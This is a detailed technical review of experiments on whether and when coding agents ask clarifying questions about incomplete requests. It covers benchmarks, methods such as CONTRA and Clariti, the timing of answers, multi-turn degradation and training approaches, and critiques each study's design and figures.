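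| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, nobody to ask | 54.8% | not given |
| Incomplete request, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Incomplete request, two agents | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Complete request | 70.4% | 72.8% |

On these figures, the single agent recovered about 41% of the performance Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost to the missing information, and the two agents together recovered about 94%. The gain also appears with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company, so it isn't specific to Claude.

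Edwards and Schuster report that the two-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This is encouraging, but complex tasks don't necessarily have more missing information. Counting how often a system asks questions about requests that are already complete would test more directly whether it asks only when it needs to.

Fang and colleagues ran such a test when they compared the two-agent method with their own. On average across four models on ClarifyCodeBench, adding an intent agent raised the share of listed questions that were asked from 19% to 24%. But precision, the share of the agent's questions that were on the list, fell from 42% to 33%. With GPT-5.5, it fell from 59% to 34%.

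The intent agent helped much less on ClarifyCodeBench than on SWE-bench Verified, likely in part because it learns from what the main agent finds in a project, and ClarifyCodeBench's self-contained tasks have no project to explore. The gap may also reflect researchers' tendency to put more care into their own method than into a competitor's.

### Keeping only the questions that change the program

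Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, first collects many possible questions and then discards most of them. It works in five steps:

1. Over several rounds, the model lists every question it can think of and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour, and questions that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it must cite the text that settles it.
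3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It runs all six on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven.
4. It keeps the question if there is an input on which at least two of the first three programs agree on one output, and at least two of the other three agree on a different output.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time. After each reply, it checks which are still open, and it stops when none is worth asking or when it has asked five.

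For the importer, one question would be whether to match customers by email or tax number. If the test inputs include two rows with the same tax number and different emails, programs that match by email would create two customers and programs that match by tax number would create one, so CONTRA would keep the question. It would drop a question about whether to hold the rows in a list or a dictionary, because either choice would produce the same customers.

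The vote in the fourth step makes the method less likely than ClarifyGPT to misclassify a bug as an ambiguity, because two programs would have to share the bug.

The test shows that an answer would change what the program does, but not that the user would care, as with the question of where the importer writes its log.

The table averages the ClarifyCodeBench results for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Recall and F1 work as they do in HiL-Bench, with the listed questions in place of blockers.

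| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Second agent (*Ask or Assume?*) | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA asked about twice as many of the listed questions as the prompt alone, with slightly better precision. It still missed 62% of the listed questions, and more than half of the questions it asked were not on the list. Some of the unlisted questions may have been reasonable ones that the benchmark's creators hadn't thought of.

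The intermediate results help explain why agents ask so little. After filtering but before asking anything, CONTRA had candidate questions that covered 50% of the listed questions. The same models covered only 19% when the prompt let them choose between asking and writing code. So they can identify many of the gaps when made to look, which counts against the idea that they don't ask simply because they can't identify what is missing. But only 22% of the candidates at that stage were on the list, and a user would not want to answer them all.

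Fang and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, using GPT-5-mini, to see which ones prevented needless questions. The full method had a precision of 36%. Precision fell to 28% without the comparison of programs, to 26% without the check for questions that the request already answers, and to 21% when the model no longer reconsidered its questions after each reply. Much of the benefit therefore comes from not asking for information the user has already given, which takes far less computing than writing and running six programs per question.

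### Better questions, slightly better code

With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised the share of listed questions that the agent asked from 15% to 37%, but the share of incomplete tasks on which the final program passed its tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, that pass rate rose from 56.1% to 57.3%.

Fang and colleagues call these gains modest. The models may have guessed many of the details correctly, in which case the questions were good but unnecessary. They may have received useful answers and failed to apply them, or the tests may not have covered the relevant behaviour. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A high score for asking is therefore weak evidence that users get better software, at least on short tasks that the models solve more than half the time anyway. The two-agent system's results on SWE-bench Verified are stronger evidence because they measure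 working code directly.

Fang and colleagues also compared CONTRA with two complete coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenHands. All three ran the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| System | Precision | Recall | Complete tasks with a needless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | 14.3% | 8.4% | 32.5% |
| CONTRA | 19.1% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The number of needless questions varied widely between harnesses running the same model. OpenHands asked about 26 of the 80 complete tasks, while Claude Code and CONTRA each asked about 4. Claude Code covered nearly as many of the listed questions as OpenHands, and CONTRA covered more than three times as many as Claude Code. These figures are weak evidence of how Claude Code behaves as most people use it, with one of Anthropic's own much larger models.

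CONTRA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A lighter version, CONTRA-Flash, first picks its top question and then tests only that one. This cut the number of candidates it had to check by 66% to 96%. F1 changed by less than 2 points with three of the models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50% to 36%, below the score for simply prompting the model.

### Reducing gaps without a question

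Fang and colleagues describe two systems that try to repair the request without involving the user. SpecFix (2025) generates several programs from a description and revises the description based on how their behaviour varies. Specine (2026) infers the specification a generated program implements, compares it with the original, and corrects the mismatch before generating code again.

These methods take none of the user's time, so they are attractive when the answer is in the request, the code or general knowledge. But they can make things worse when it isn't in any of them. For example, a request rewritten to include "match customers by email" is clear and complete, so the agent would have no reason to ask about tax numbers.

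Fang and colleagues also built a Claude Code plugin that lets the agent finish and then explains the agent's choices. The plugin combines the agent's report with an independent review of the changes. For each unresolved decision, it shows what the request left open, what the agent did and what the agent could have done instead. For some decisions, it writes a test that passes on the agent's version and fails on the alternative.

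In the 40-task trial of Claude Code's reports, the plugin raised the share of decisions that came with all three pieces of information from 2 of 70 to about 31 of 67. In one demonstration, the agent wrote the code in 40 seconds, and the report took another 90 seconds. The whole run cost $0.70, of which the plugin accounted for $0.23.

This turns many silent assumptions into stated ones without interrupting anybody. No developers read the reports in the trial, so it is unclear how many wrong assumptions they would catch. People might also skip a report that lists five decisions after every small change.

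### What an invitation costs in needless questions

The detection results from Vijayvargiya and colleagues make it possible to estimate whether inviting an agent to ask questions saves the user time. Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests have a gap only the user can fill, and that the user's answer always fills it. As in the importer example, an interruption takes 5 minutes, and going ahead without asking about a real gap loses 18 minutes on average.

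| Model and wording | Useful interruptions | Needless interruptions | Gaps missed | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder, any wording | 0 | 0 | 20 | 360 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 11 | 6 | 9 | 246 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 16 | 2 | 4 | 159 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, neutral | 4 | 0 | 16 | 311 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 18 | 19 | 2 | 219 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 18 | 29 | 2 | 270 |
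| Deepseek-v2, neutral | 14 | 24 | 6 | 301 |
| Deepseek-v2, strong | 1 | 3 | 19 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 19 | 74 | 1 | 488 |

The best wording varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the strong invitation, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate one and Deepseek-v2 with the neutral one. With the strong invitation, Llama did worse than an agent that never asks, even though Llama missed the fewest gaps.

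The result also depends on how many requests are incomplete. With the same time figures, the strong invitation to Claude Sonnet 4 takes less time than never asking when more than about 1.4% of requests are incomplete. The threshold is about 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate invitation and about 28% for Llama with the strong one. A model that rarely asks needless questions is therefore safe to encourage to ask, even when nobody knows how many requests are incomplete.

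The results suggest treating current models differently depending on how they err. GPT-5.5 asks few questions, but most are good, so it has the most to gain from a step that makes it look for gaps. In Fang and colleagues' test, that step more than doubled the number of gaps it asked about, while its precision fell from 59% to 50%. GPT-5.2 already asks in most runs, and Pu and colleagues' planning prompt mainly gave it more to ask about. It would probably benefit more from an instruction like the busy executive's, although Pu and colleagues tested that one only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

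A developer who changes the wording should therefore test it on complete requests as well as incomplete ones, and repeat the test when the model changes. Llama 3.1 would have looked like the best model if the experiment had included only incomplete requests.

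## Experiments on when the answer arrives and how much work is wasted

An agent can ask a good question too late. If it learns about tax numbers only after it has written and tested the importer and changed other code to match, the answer may save much less work than it would have at the start. Gulati and colleagues measured this loss by giving agents the missing fact at fixed points in a run.

### How finished work limits the value of an answer

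Their model starts with commitment, C(t), the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. This share puts a ceiling on what the answer can be worth:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

In the importer example, the answer is worth 18 minutes at the start. A run might then go like this:

| Point in the run | Actions that depend on how customers are matched | C(t) | Most the answer can be worth |
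|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 actions, all spent reading files | 0 of 10 | 0 | 18 minutes |
| After 20, with the matching code and a test written | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 13.5 minutes |
| After 40, with old duplicates merged and invoices changed | 24 of 40 | 0.6 | 7.2 minutes |

The true value may be below the ceiling, because the agent also has to reconcile its old work with the answer.

The model assumes the agent cannot undo committed actions. That is roughly right once the importer has merged real customer records, but an agent can replace a line of code in one step. The model also weights every action equally, so overwriting a thousand tax numbers counts the same as renaming a variable.

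Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to grow at different speeds for LHAW's four kinds of missing information. A wrong idea of the goal or the context affects nearly everything the agent does next, so answers about either should lose value quickly. A missing input affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent may find it by exploring, so an answer about it should lose value more slowly. They expected it to be disruptive if the agent learned of a constraint late, since it may already have broken it.

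### Supplying the missing fact at a chosen moment

The experiment used 84 task variants from LHAW: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. Each model first attempted the task with the complete request, to establish a typical run length. In later runs, the harness inserted a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length. If the typical run took 40 actions, the message arrived at action 4, 12, 20, 28 or 36. The message was worded as an afterthought, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."

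The agents had no tool for asking questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that a fact was missing. The experiment had 6,048 runs, including three attempts per condition and further runs in which the agents never received the fact. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all three sets of tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

### Late answers still helped on coding tasks

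The table gives pass@3 on SWE-Bench Pro. The number after each kind of information is the number of pairs of task variant and model in its timed results.

| Missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
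| Input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Context (12) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

In all four rows, agents that received the fact at 70% or 90% did better than agents that never received it. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the middle of a run leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The only score below "never" is for context at 50%, where the gap is about one pair out of 12.

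Late answers also kept much of their value. When agents learned the goal 90% of the way through a run, they recovered about two-thirds of what they had lost by not knowing it, compared with about 60% for inputs and about half for constraints. If the commitment model is right, at most about a third of the work on the goal tasks was unrecoverable even then. A likely reason is that the hidden tests are run only on the final code, so an agent that rewrites its work in time loses nothing.

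The samples are small, though. The fall in the goal score from 0.86 to 0.71 is a difference of three pairs (18 to 15), and the score is higher at 70% than at 50%. The "never" column may also include up to four extra pairs, but even if the agents failed on all four, the goal score for the rest would be about 0.55, well below 0.71.

Two features of the design could make late answers look better than they are. Gulati and colleagues kept some SWE-Bench Pro tasks in which the complete run took a single action, so all five messages arrived at once. This reduces the measured difference between early and late answers. A late message may also prompt the agent to check its work again, whatever the message contains. A run in which the user sent an irrelevant remark at 90% would separate that effect from the value of the fact. Gulati and colleagues suggest that a fact may be more noticeable in a separate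 message than inside a long description, which could help explain why some early answers led to better results than the complete request.

### Short tool-use tasks left less time to recover

On MCP-Atlas, supplying the missing goal helped most when it arrived very early. Pass@3 was 0.80 with the complete request and 0.78 when the goal arrived 10% of the way through, but it fell to 0.50 at 30%, 0.44 at 50% and 0.39 at 70%. Agents that never learned the goal scored 0.40, so learning it at 70% gave no benefit. These figures cover 18 pairs.

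In one of these tasks, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a simple table format, but all three models chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. When it came at the 90% mark, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

These runs take only 6 to 20 actions when the agent has the complete request. An answer at 10% therefore arrives at the first or second action, and an answer at 70% arrives between the fourth and the fourteenth. A coding agent on a long task may still be reading files 10% of the way through.

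MCP-Atlas also comes closest to supporting the abstract's claim. When the missing fact was an input, an answer at 90% gave 0.25, compared with 0.33 for no answer, a difference of about two of the 28 pairs. TheAgentCompany adds little on timing, because agents solved at most 29% of those tasks even with complete requests.

Gulati and colleagues argue that these timing patterns come from the tasks rather than from particular models, because the models' results correlate. The correlations are highest on TheAgentCompany, at 0.78 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. But timing made almost no difference on that set, so the correlations there probably arise because the same tasks are hard for all the models. Across all three sets of tasks, the correlations are lower, at 0.34 to 0.67.

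### When agents choose the moment themselves

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking questions and let them decide when to use it. Each model completed 100 sessions on office tasks from TheAgentCompany. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to ask for missing details, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would ask without encouragement.

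| Model | Sessions with a question | Total questions | Average point of first question | Sessions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | none | not given |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks within the best window, which they put at the first 10% of the run for questions about goals. That window comes mainly from the short MCP-Atlas tasks. On the office tasks where the models asked questions, an early answer about the goal was no better than a late one. The test shows that agents often ask in the middle of a run, but not how much they lose by waiting.

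The ask rates are also much lower than in Pu and colleagues' experiment, where even Gemini 3 Flash asked in about a third of runs. Both experiments used the same collection of office tasks and a similar warning, but Gulati and colleagues used only seven of the underlying tasks, which may account for part of the gap. A model's ask rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave on other work.

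The commitment model suggests that an agent can explore first and still ask early enough for the answer to be useful. Reading the importer and the database schema commits the agent to nothing, so a question after ten actions of reading is as useful as one at the start. The agent is also more likely to know what to ask after reading. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer gaps when it could not look at the databases. The question starts to become less useful when the agent writes code that depends on the answer.

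### Counting wasted actions

An agent can get full marks on pass@3 even if it threw away half its work before reaching a correct result. To estimate that waste, Gulati and colleagues examined the agent's actions before it received the missing fact. They counted an action as wasted if its effect did not appear in a run with the complete request.

On SWE-Bench Pro, agents wasted an average of 0.7 actions when the fact arrived at 10% of the run, 4.3 at 30%, 5.0 at 50%, 8.3 at 70% and 10.4 at 90%. Part of this rise is automatic, because a later message comes after more actions that could count as wasted. From 30% onwards, agents wasted 1.0 to 1.4 actions for each tenth of the run before the fact arrived, with no clear upward trend. This suggests that waste builds up fairly steadily, rather than faster as the agent commits itself further.

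Gulati and colleagues describe the measure as an upper bound, since an agent may learn something useful from a step that a fully informed agent would skip. If the importer agent reads an old script to see how it matched customers, that step counts as wasted even if it turns up a bug. Two runs with the same complete request can also take different routes. On MCP-Atlas, 38% of the actions before the 10% mark counted as wasted, although the agents had taken only one or two actions by then. Comparing runs that were given the complete request with each other would show how much of the measured waste is ordinary variation.

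The measure also leaves out everything after the answer arrives, including the work of removing the old code. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a study of agents that navigate websites, uses a method that would capture this later work. It counts the actions an agent needs to succeed after the user changes the request, and compares the whole run with an uninterrupted one.

### More solved tasks, but not shorter runs

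Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents working on shortened GitHub issues did not finish in fewer steps when they had to ask questions, although early answers might be expected to prevent wasted work. Claude Sonnet 4 took about 65 steps without a user and 75 with one. Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 either way.

Claude's figures come from different sets of issues, because the researchers ran it without a user on only 100 of the 500. Asking questions also takes steps, which may account for part of the increase. A run can be short because the agent gave up or settled for a wrong solution. Asking would still reduce the number of steps per solved issue if it raised Claude's success rate by more than about 15% in relative terms.

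The evidence that answers help agents solve more tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they shorten runs. Neither result includes human rework, which is most of R in the ask-or-guess rule, because nobody in these experiments had to notice a wrong importer, explain the mistake or review a second version. To measure that time, researchers would have to give real users the same tasks with and without early questions, and time them from the first request until they accepted the code.

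### When the facts arrive one turn at a time

A user may also supply missing facts without waiting for a question, often after seeing a first attempt. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete requests into small pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and a simulated user then revealed at most one more piece per turn. In the importer example, the user might begin with "write a function that imports customers" and only later mention tax numbers.

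The six kinds of task included 100 short Python problems. The models had no project to search and no instruction to look for missing information. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so a model could try several times and needed to succeed only once.

To check that splitting the request had not damaged it, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces at once as a list. These are the average scores on the Python problems for five of the stronger models:

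| Model | Original request | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |

The 15 models' average score on these problems fell from 72% to 51%. They averaged 66% on the list version, so rewording explains about 6 points of the fall and gradual delivery about 15. The relative drop for code, about 30%, was smaller than the 39% average across all six kinds of task.

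An agent that asks one question and gets one answer has a much shorter conversation than this. But in a smaller test on 31 requests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became much less reliable when the user split the request into only two pieces.

### Evidence that early assumptions persist

The best evidence that a model's early attempts hurt its later answers comes from a test in which the user repeated all the facts at the end. On four kinds of task, including code, GPT-4o scored 59% when the facts arrived one at a time and 77% when the user then restated them in a final message. It scored 91% when a new conversation opened with the same list. The model had the same facts in the last two cases, so the 14-point difference probably comes from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own earlier answers.

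Laban and colleagues also compared conversations by when the model first attempted a full solution. On the code and maths problems, the average score was 31% when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64% when it came in the last fifth. This comparison is weaker because the models chose when to answer and may have waited longer on certain problems. A correct answer also ended the conversation, so if the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, every correct first attempt would fall in the last fifth. That would not explain the steady rise from 31% to 60% across the earlier fifths.

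Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the model received the facts gradually and 668 when it had the complete request. Laban and colleagues suggest that models keep building on earlier attempts instead of discarding the assumptions in them. A user who supplies the facts gradually may get a working importer with leftover code that matches customers by email.

They recommend asking the model to consolidate everything said so far and taking the result to a new conversation. This is harder with a coding agent, because starting a new conversation does not undo the agent's changes to files. The user would also have to restore the old code, or the agent might treat its earlier guess as an established rule.

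### Results with 2026 models

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested the same idea with coding agents on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each time the agent submitted its work, the harness sent the next part of the request, and scored only the last submission. In the version closest to the 2025 design, the user added information twice. GPT-5.1's resolve rate fell from 72% with the complete request to 50%, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 86% to 80%, or three tasks. GPT-5.5's score fell more on online research, from 65% to 46%.

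In a harder version, the user also changed details and switched from one task to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the coding tasks fell from 86% to 84%, and Kimi K2.6's fell from 86% to 72%. Three models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero. Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn, so those zeros may reflect the limit more than a failure to follow the user.

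The weakness persists, but it varies more between models than it did in 2025. Outside coding, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same pattern in systems that look up documents before answering. Most of these systems lost accuracy when the question arrived over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy.

A late answer can also damage parts of the program that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 tasks whose requirements grew over eight turns. Depending on the model, behaviour that had been correct earlier broke in 40% to 73% of the tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. An agent that is told about tax numbers late might fix the matching but break the rule for choosing a customer's name, so the user would need to retest the whole importer.

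## Experiments that train models to ask

Prompts and added software leave the model itself unchanged, so their effect may disappear when a developer removes them. Training could build the habit of asking into the model, but researchers first have to decide what to reward. Under the ask-or-guess rule, a good reward would be the value of the final result minus the value of the user's time spent. Computing this for a coding agent takes a lot of compute, because measuring the value of each candidate question would require a complete run. The experiments below therefore reward things that are easier to measure, and the trained models tend to be good at those things.

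### Imitating examples of questions

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. ClarifyCoder, the trained model that asked for the rest of an unfinished description, came from this method. Wu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took about 10,000 programming problems from APPS, a public collection.
2. They had Google's Gemini rewrite each problem three times, to make it ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.
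3. They showed Gemini the original and the rewritten problem and had it write clarifying questions about the rewritten one. This gave 29,896 pairs of a damaged problem and a reply that asks about it.
4. They trained DeepSeek Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to produce those replies.

The test used HumanEvalComm V2, a revision of Wu and Fard's damaged exercises that rewords problems that hadn't really needed a question. After training, the share of replies that asked a question rose from 24.1% to 63.6%, and the share that asked a good question, as judged by a language model, rose from 21.3% to 51.9%. About 82% of the trained model's questions were good, compared with 88% before training, so most of the improvement came from asking more often.

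When Wu and colleagues prompted the original model with up to five worked examples, or told it to reason step by step, it still asked clarifying questions far less often than ClarifyCoder.

However, the trained model wrote worse programs after it received answers. It solved 29.4% of the damaged problems in the second round, compared with 42.0% for the original model. The loss depended on the type of damage:

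| Type of problem | Asked a question, before and after training | Solved in the second round, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15% → 63% | 48% → 24% |
| Contradictory | 2% → 49% | 67% → 36% |
| Incomplete | 51% → 76% | 32% → 32% |

The original model solved two-thirds of the contradictory problems while asking almost no questions, so it could usually guess which statement to follow. The problems come from HumanEval, a public benchmark, so models may have memorized some of the solutions. CodeQwen1.5 Chat never asked a question and still solved 47.6% of the damaged problems, more than any other model tested. Wu and colleagues suspect that its training data included the benchmark.

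The original model's good guesses explain why asking questions helped little, but not why the trained model did worse. The cause may be the training examples, which all end with a question. The model therefore never practised turning an answer into code, and in the second round it may sometimes have asked again instead of writing a program.

ClarifyCoder kept its programming ability on complete problems, solving 74.9% of the original HumanEval exercises, compared with 73.6% before training. If the prompt allowed questions, each one would have counted as a failure, so the model can have asked needless questions on at most about a quarter of these problems. If the prompt allowed only code, the score can't be used to estimate how often the model asks needlessly.

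A developer can add complete problems to the training data to show the model when to write code immediately. A model trained on a mix with 20% damaged problems asked a question in 43% of its replies to the test problems, compared with 57% for the equivalent version trained only on damaged problems. Wu and colleagues treat the higher rate as better, but the test contained only damaged problems, so it could not show whether the mixed version also asked fewer needless questions.

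### Separating the decision to ask from the question

Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained one small model to decide whether a request is clear and another to write clarifying questions. The first model, trained on 4,161 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, rates a request's clarity on a four-point scale. If it rates the request as unclear, the second model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma trained on 9,969 further examples, writes one or more questions. After the user replies, the first model checks the request again. A copy of Gemma without this additional training writes the final code.

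In one example, a JavaScript function contains only a note to fetch a user's data from an online service. The system asks which fields to return and what to do if the request fails. The user answers only the first question, and the assistant then writes code that uses its own choice of failure handling and a made-up address for the service. Neither question covered the address, so the code would fail until the user supplied the real one.

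Computing students with two to four years of programming experience compared questions from the trained model and untrained Gemma on 100 vague requests. They preferred the trained model's questions for precision in 68% of cases and for fit with the task in 45%. They preferred its final answers for precision in 82%. This is one of the few results with human judges, but the requests were other people's, so the students could not tell whether the code did what they themselves had wanted.

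The design lets a developer test the first model on complete requests, measure how often it wrongly calls for a question, and adjust it without retraining the model that writes code.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

In ordinary preference training, the rater compares two possible next messages without seeing the better answer that a question might lead to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation continue before judging the messages.

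Their method would work like this on the importer. Suppose half of users want to match customers by email and half by tax number, and the model has three possible replies:

- It builds an importer that matches by email. This satisfies half the users, so it scores 0.5.
- It asks which field identifies a customer. Each simulated user answers, the model builds what that user wants, and the reply scores 1.
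- It asks where to write the log, and then matches by email anyway. This also scores 0.5.

The question about customers beats the direct answer. The question about the log only ties with the direct answer, and the method breaks ties in favour of answering directly. The model then trains on these preferences.

Zhang and colleagues used short factual questions rather than code. Some were real Google searches for which people had found several correct answers, depending on how they read the question. They first trained three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then sampled six clarifying questions for each factual question and ranked them in two ways. One ranking used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies. The other used the answers that simulated users eventually received.

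The table shows F1 scores on a test of 1,960 searches. Here, F1 measures how well the system's answers matched those that different users expected.

| Base model | Answers directly | Asks, imitation only | Asks, ranked by single replies | Asks, ranked by later answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

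Ranking by later answers beat ranking by single replies by 4 to 6 points with all three models. With Llama 3, the single-reply ranking did slightly worse than imitation alone. This supports the argument that raters who see only the next message judge questions poorly. But every version that asked questions did so every time, so the comparison concerns which question to ask and does not show that ordinary preference training makes models ask less.

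### Learning when to ask proved harder

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could ask a clarifying question or answer directly. For Llama 2, training on later answers raised the ask rate from 12% to 56% and F1 from 21.3 to 24.3. Its decisions about when to ask matched human labels of which searches were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a version that asked equally often but at random.

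Those percentages imply that the model asked about roughly 58% of the ambiguous searches and 53% of the clear ones. Since about 60% of the searches were ambiguous, always asking would have matched the labels more often than this model did. A separate classifier, trained only to decide when to ask, reached 59.0%, which is also no better than always asking.

Human labels may not be the best standard, though, because a search with two meanings isn't worth asking about if the model would get both answers wrong. The trained model did better by another measure, as its decisions to answer directly were correct 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% at random. It had learned something about when it could answer, but very little about when a person would see an ambiguity.

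The method also doesn't count the user's time, except to break ties, so it favors asking a question even if that leads to the right answer for only one more user in a hundred. In the importer example, a question takes 5 minutes and a wrong choice wastes 60, so asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct result by more than about 8 percentage points. A developer could build this into Zhang and colleagues' method by subtracting 0.08 from the score of every reply that asks a question.

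Zhang and colleagues' simulated user may have made questions look more useful than they are. GPT-4 played the user and could see the expected answer when it replied. Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that contained the answer itself, but a reply such as "the one from the 1990s" could still narrow the search. The results on clear searches suggest this problem. These searches have a single correct answer and little to clarify, yet Llama 2's F1 rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that clarifying questions can help even when a request is unambiguous. Much of the gain might disappear with a person who doesn't know the answer.

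In these tests, a separate model wrote the answer after the user replied. When Zhang and colleagues merged the two models, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points. A similar conflict between learning to ask and learning to use the user's reply may explain why ClarifyCoder wrote weaker programs after clarification.

### Measuring which information helps an agent

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured what makes a clarifying question useful, and then trained on those measurements. They thought judging questions by their outcomes would take too much computation, because it would mean running a coding agent, often for dozens of steps, for each set of questions the model tries.

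Researchers read the reviewers' notes on 112 badly underspecified SWE-bench issues and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified three times, hiding different categories each time. A fixed coding agent attempted 700 of these versions and solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues.

To divide this loss among the categories, the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict success from which categories were visible. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the categories could be added. Averaging is needed because a category's effect depends on what else is visible. An error message may help a lot when the issue contains nothing else, but much less when the issue already includes steps to trigger the bug.

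The resulting weights became part of the reward used to train a model called Clariti. The table also shows how often two models later asked about each category.

| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of Clariti's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to implement the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
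| Steps that reproduce the problem | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents and links | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are uncertain because the margins of error overlap. They also argue that the information most often missing is not the information that matters most, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In the text, expected behaviour is missing most often, from 65% of the issues, while the table of categories gives that figure for error information. If the table is right, the information most often missing is also the most important.

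The weights also suit bug reports better than other requests. A question about whether to use email or tax number would count as a question about what the software should do, a category with less than a third of the weight given to error messages. Yet an agent can often get an error message itself by running the code, but only the user may know what counts as a duplicate customer.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

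Vijayvargiya and colleagues also examined which questions users can answer. They had GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano write questions about 500 shortened issues. A question counted as answerable if the complete issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions were usually about something the user could copy, observe or try, such as a stack trace to share. A question about the order in which internal components run was not answerable.

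They trained Clariti from Qwen3 8B, an open model. It first imitated 3,000 examples, and then learned by reinforcement learning on 1,000 further issues from other projects. For each issue, it wrote eight sets of questions, and a larger Qwen model scored each set in four stages:

1. **Redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. If the issue says the build fails with exit code 1, asking for the exit code lowers this score.
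2. **Variety:** the share that are specific to this issue, rather than stock questions the model also uses elsewhere.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the complete issue can answer.
4. **Relevance:** the average weight of the categories the questions cover.

A set of questions that scored below 0.5 on either of the first two stages got nothing for the later stages. Otherwise, the reward was the average of the four scores. The order matters because questions about information already in the issue are always answerable, so without the first stage the model could earn a good score by asking them.

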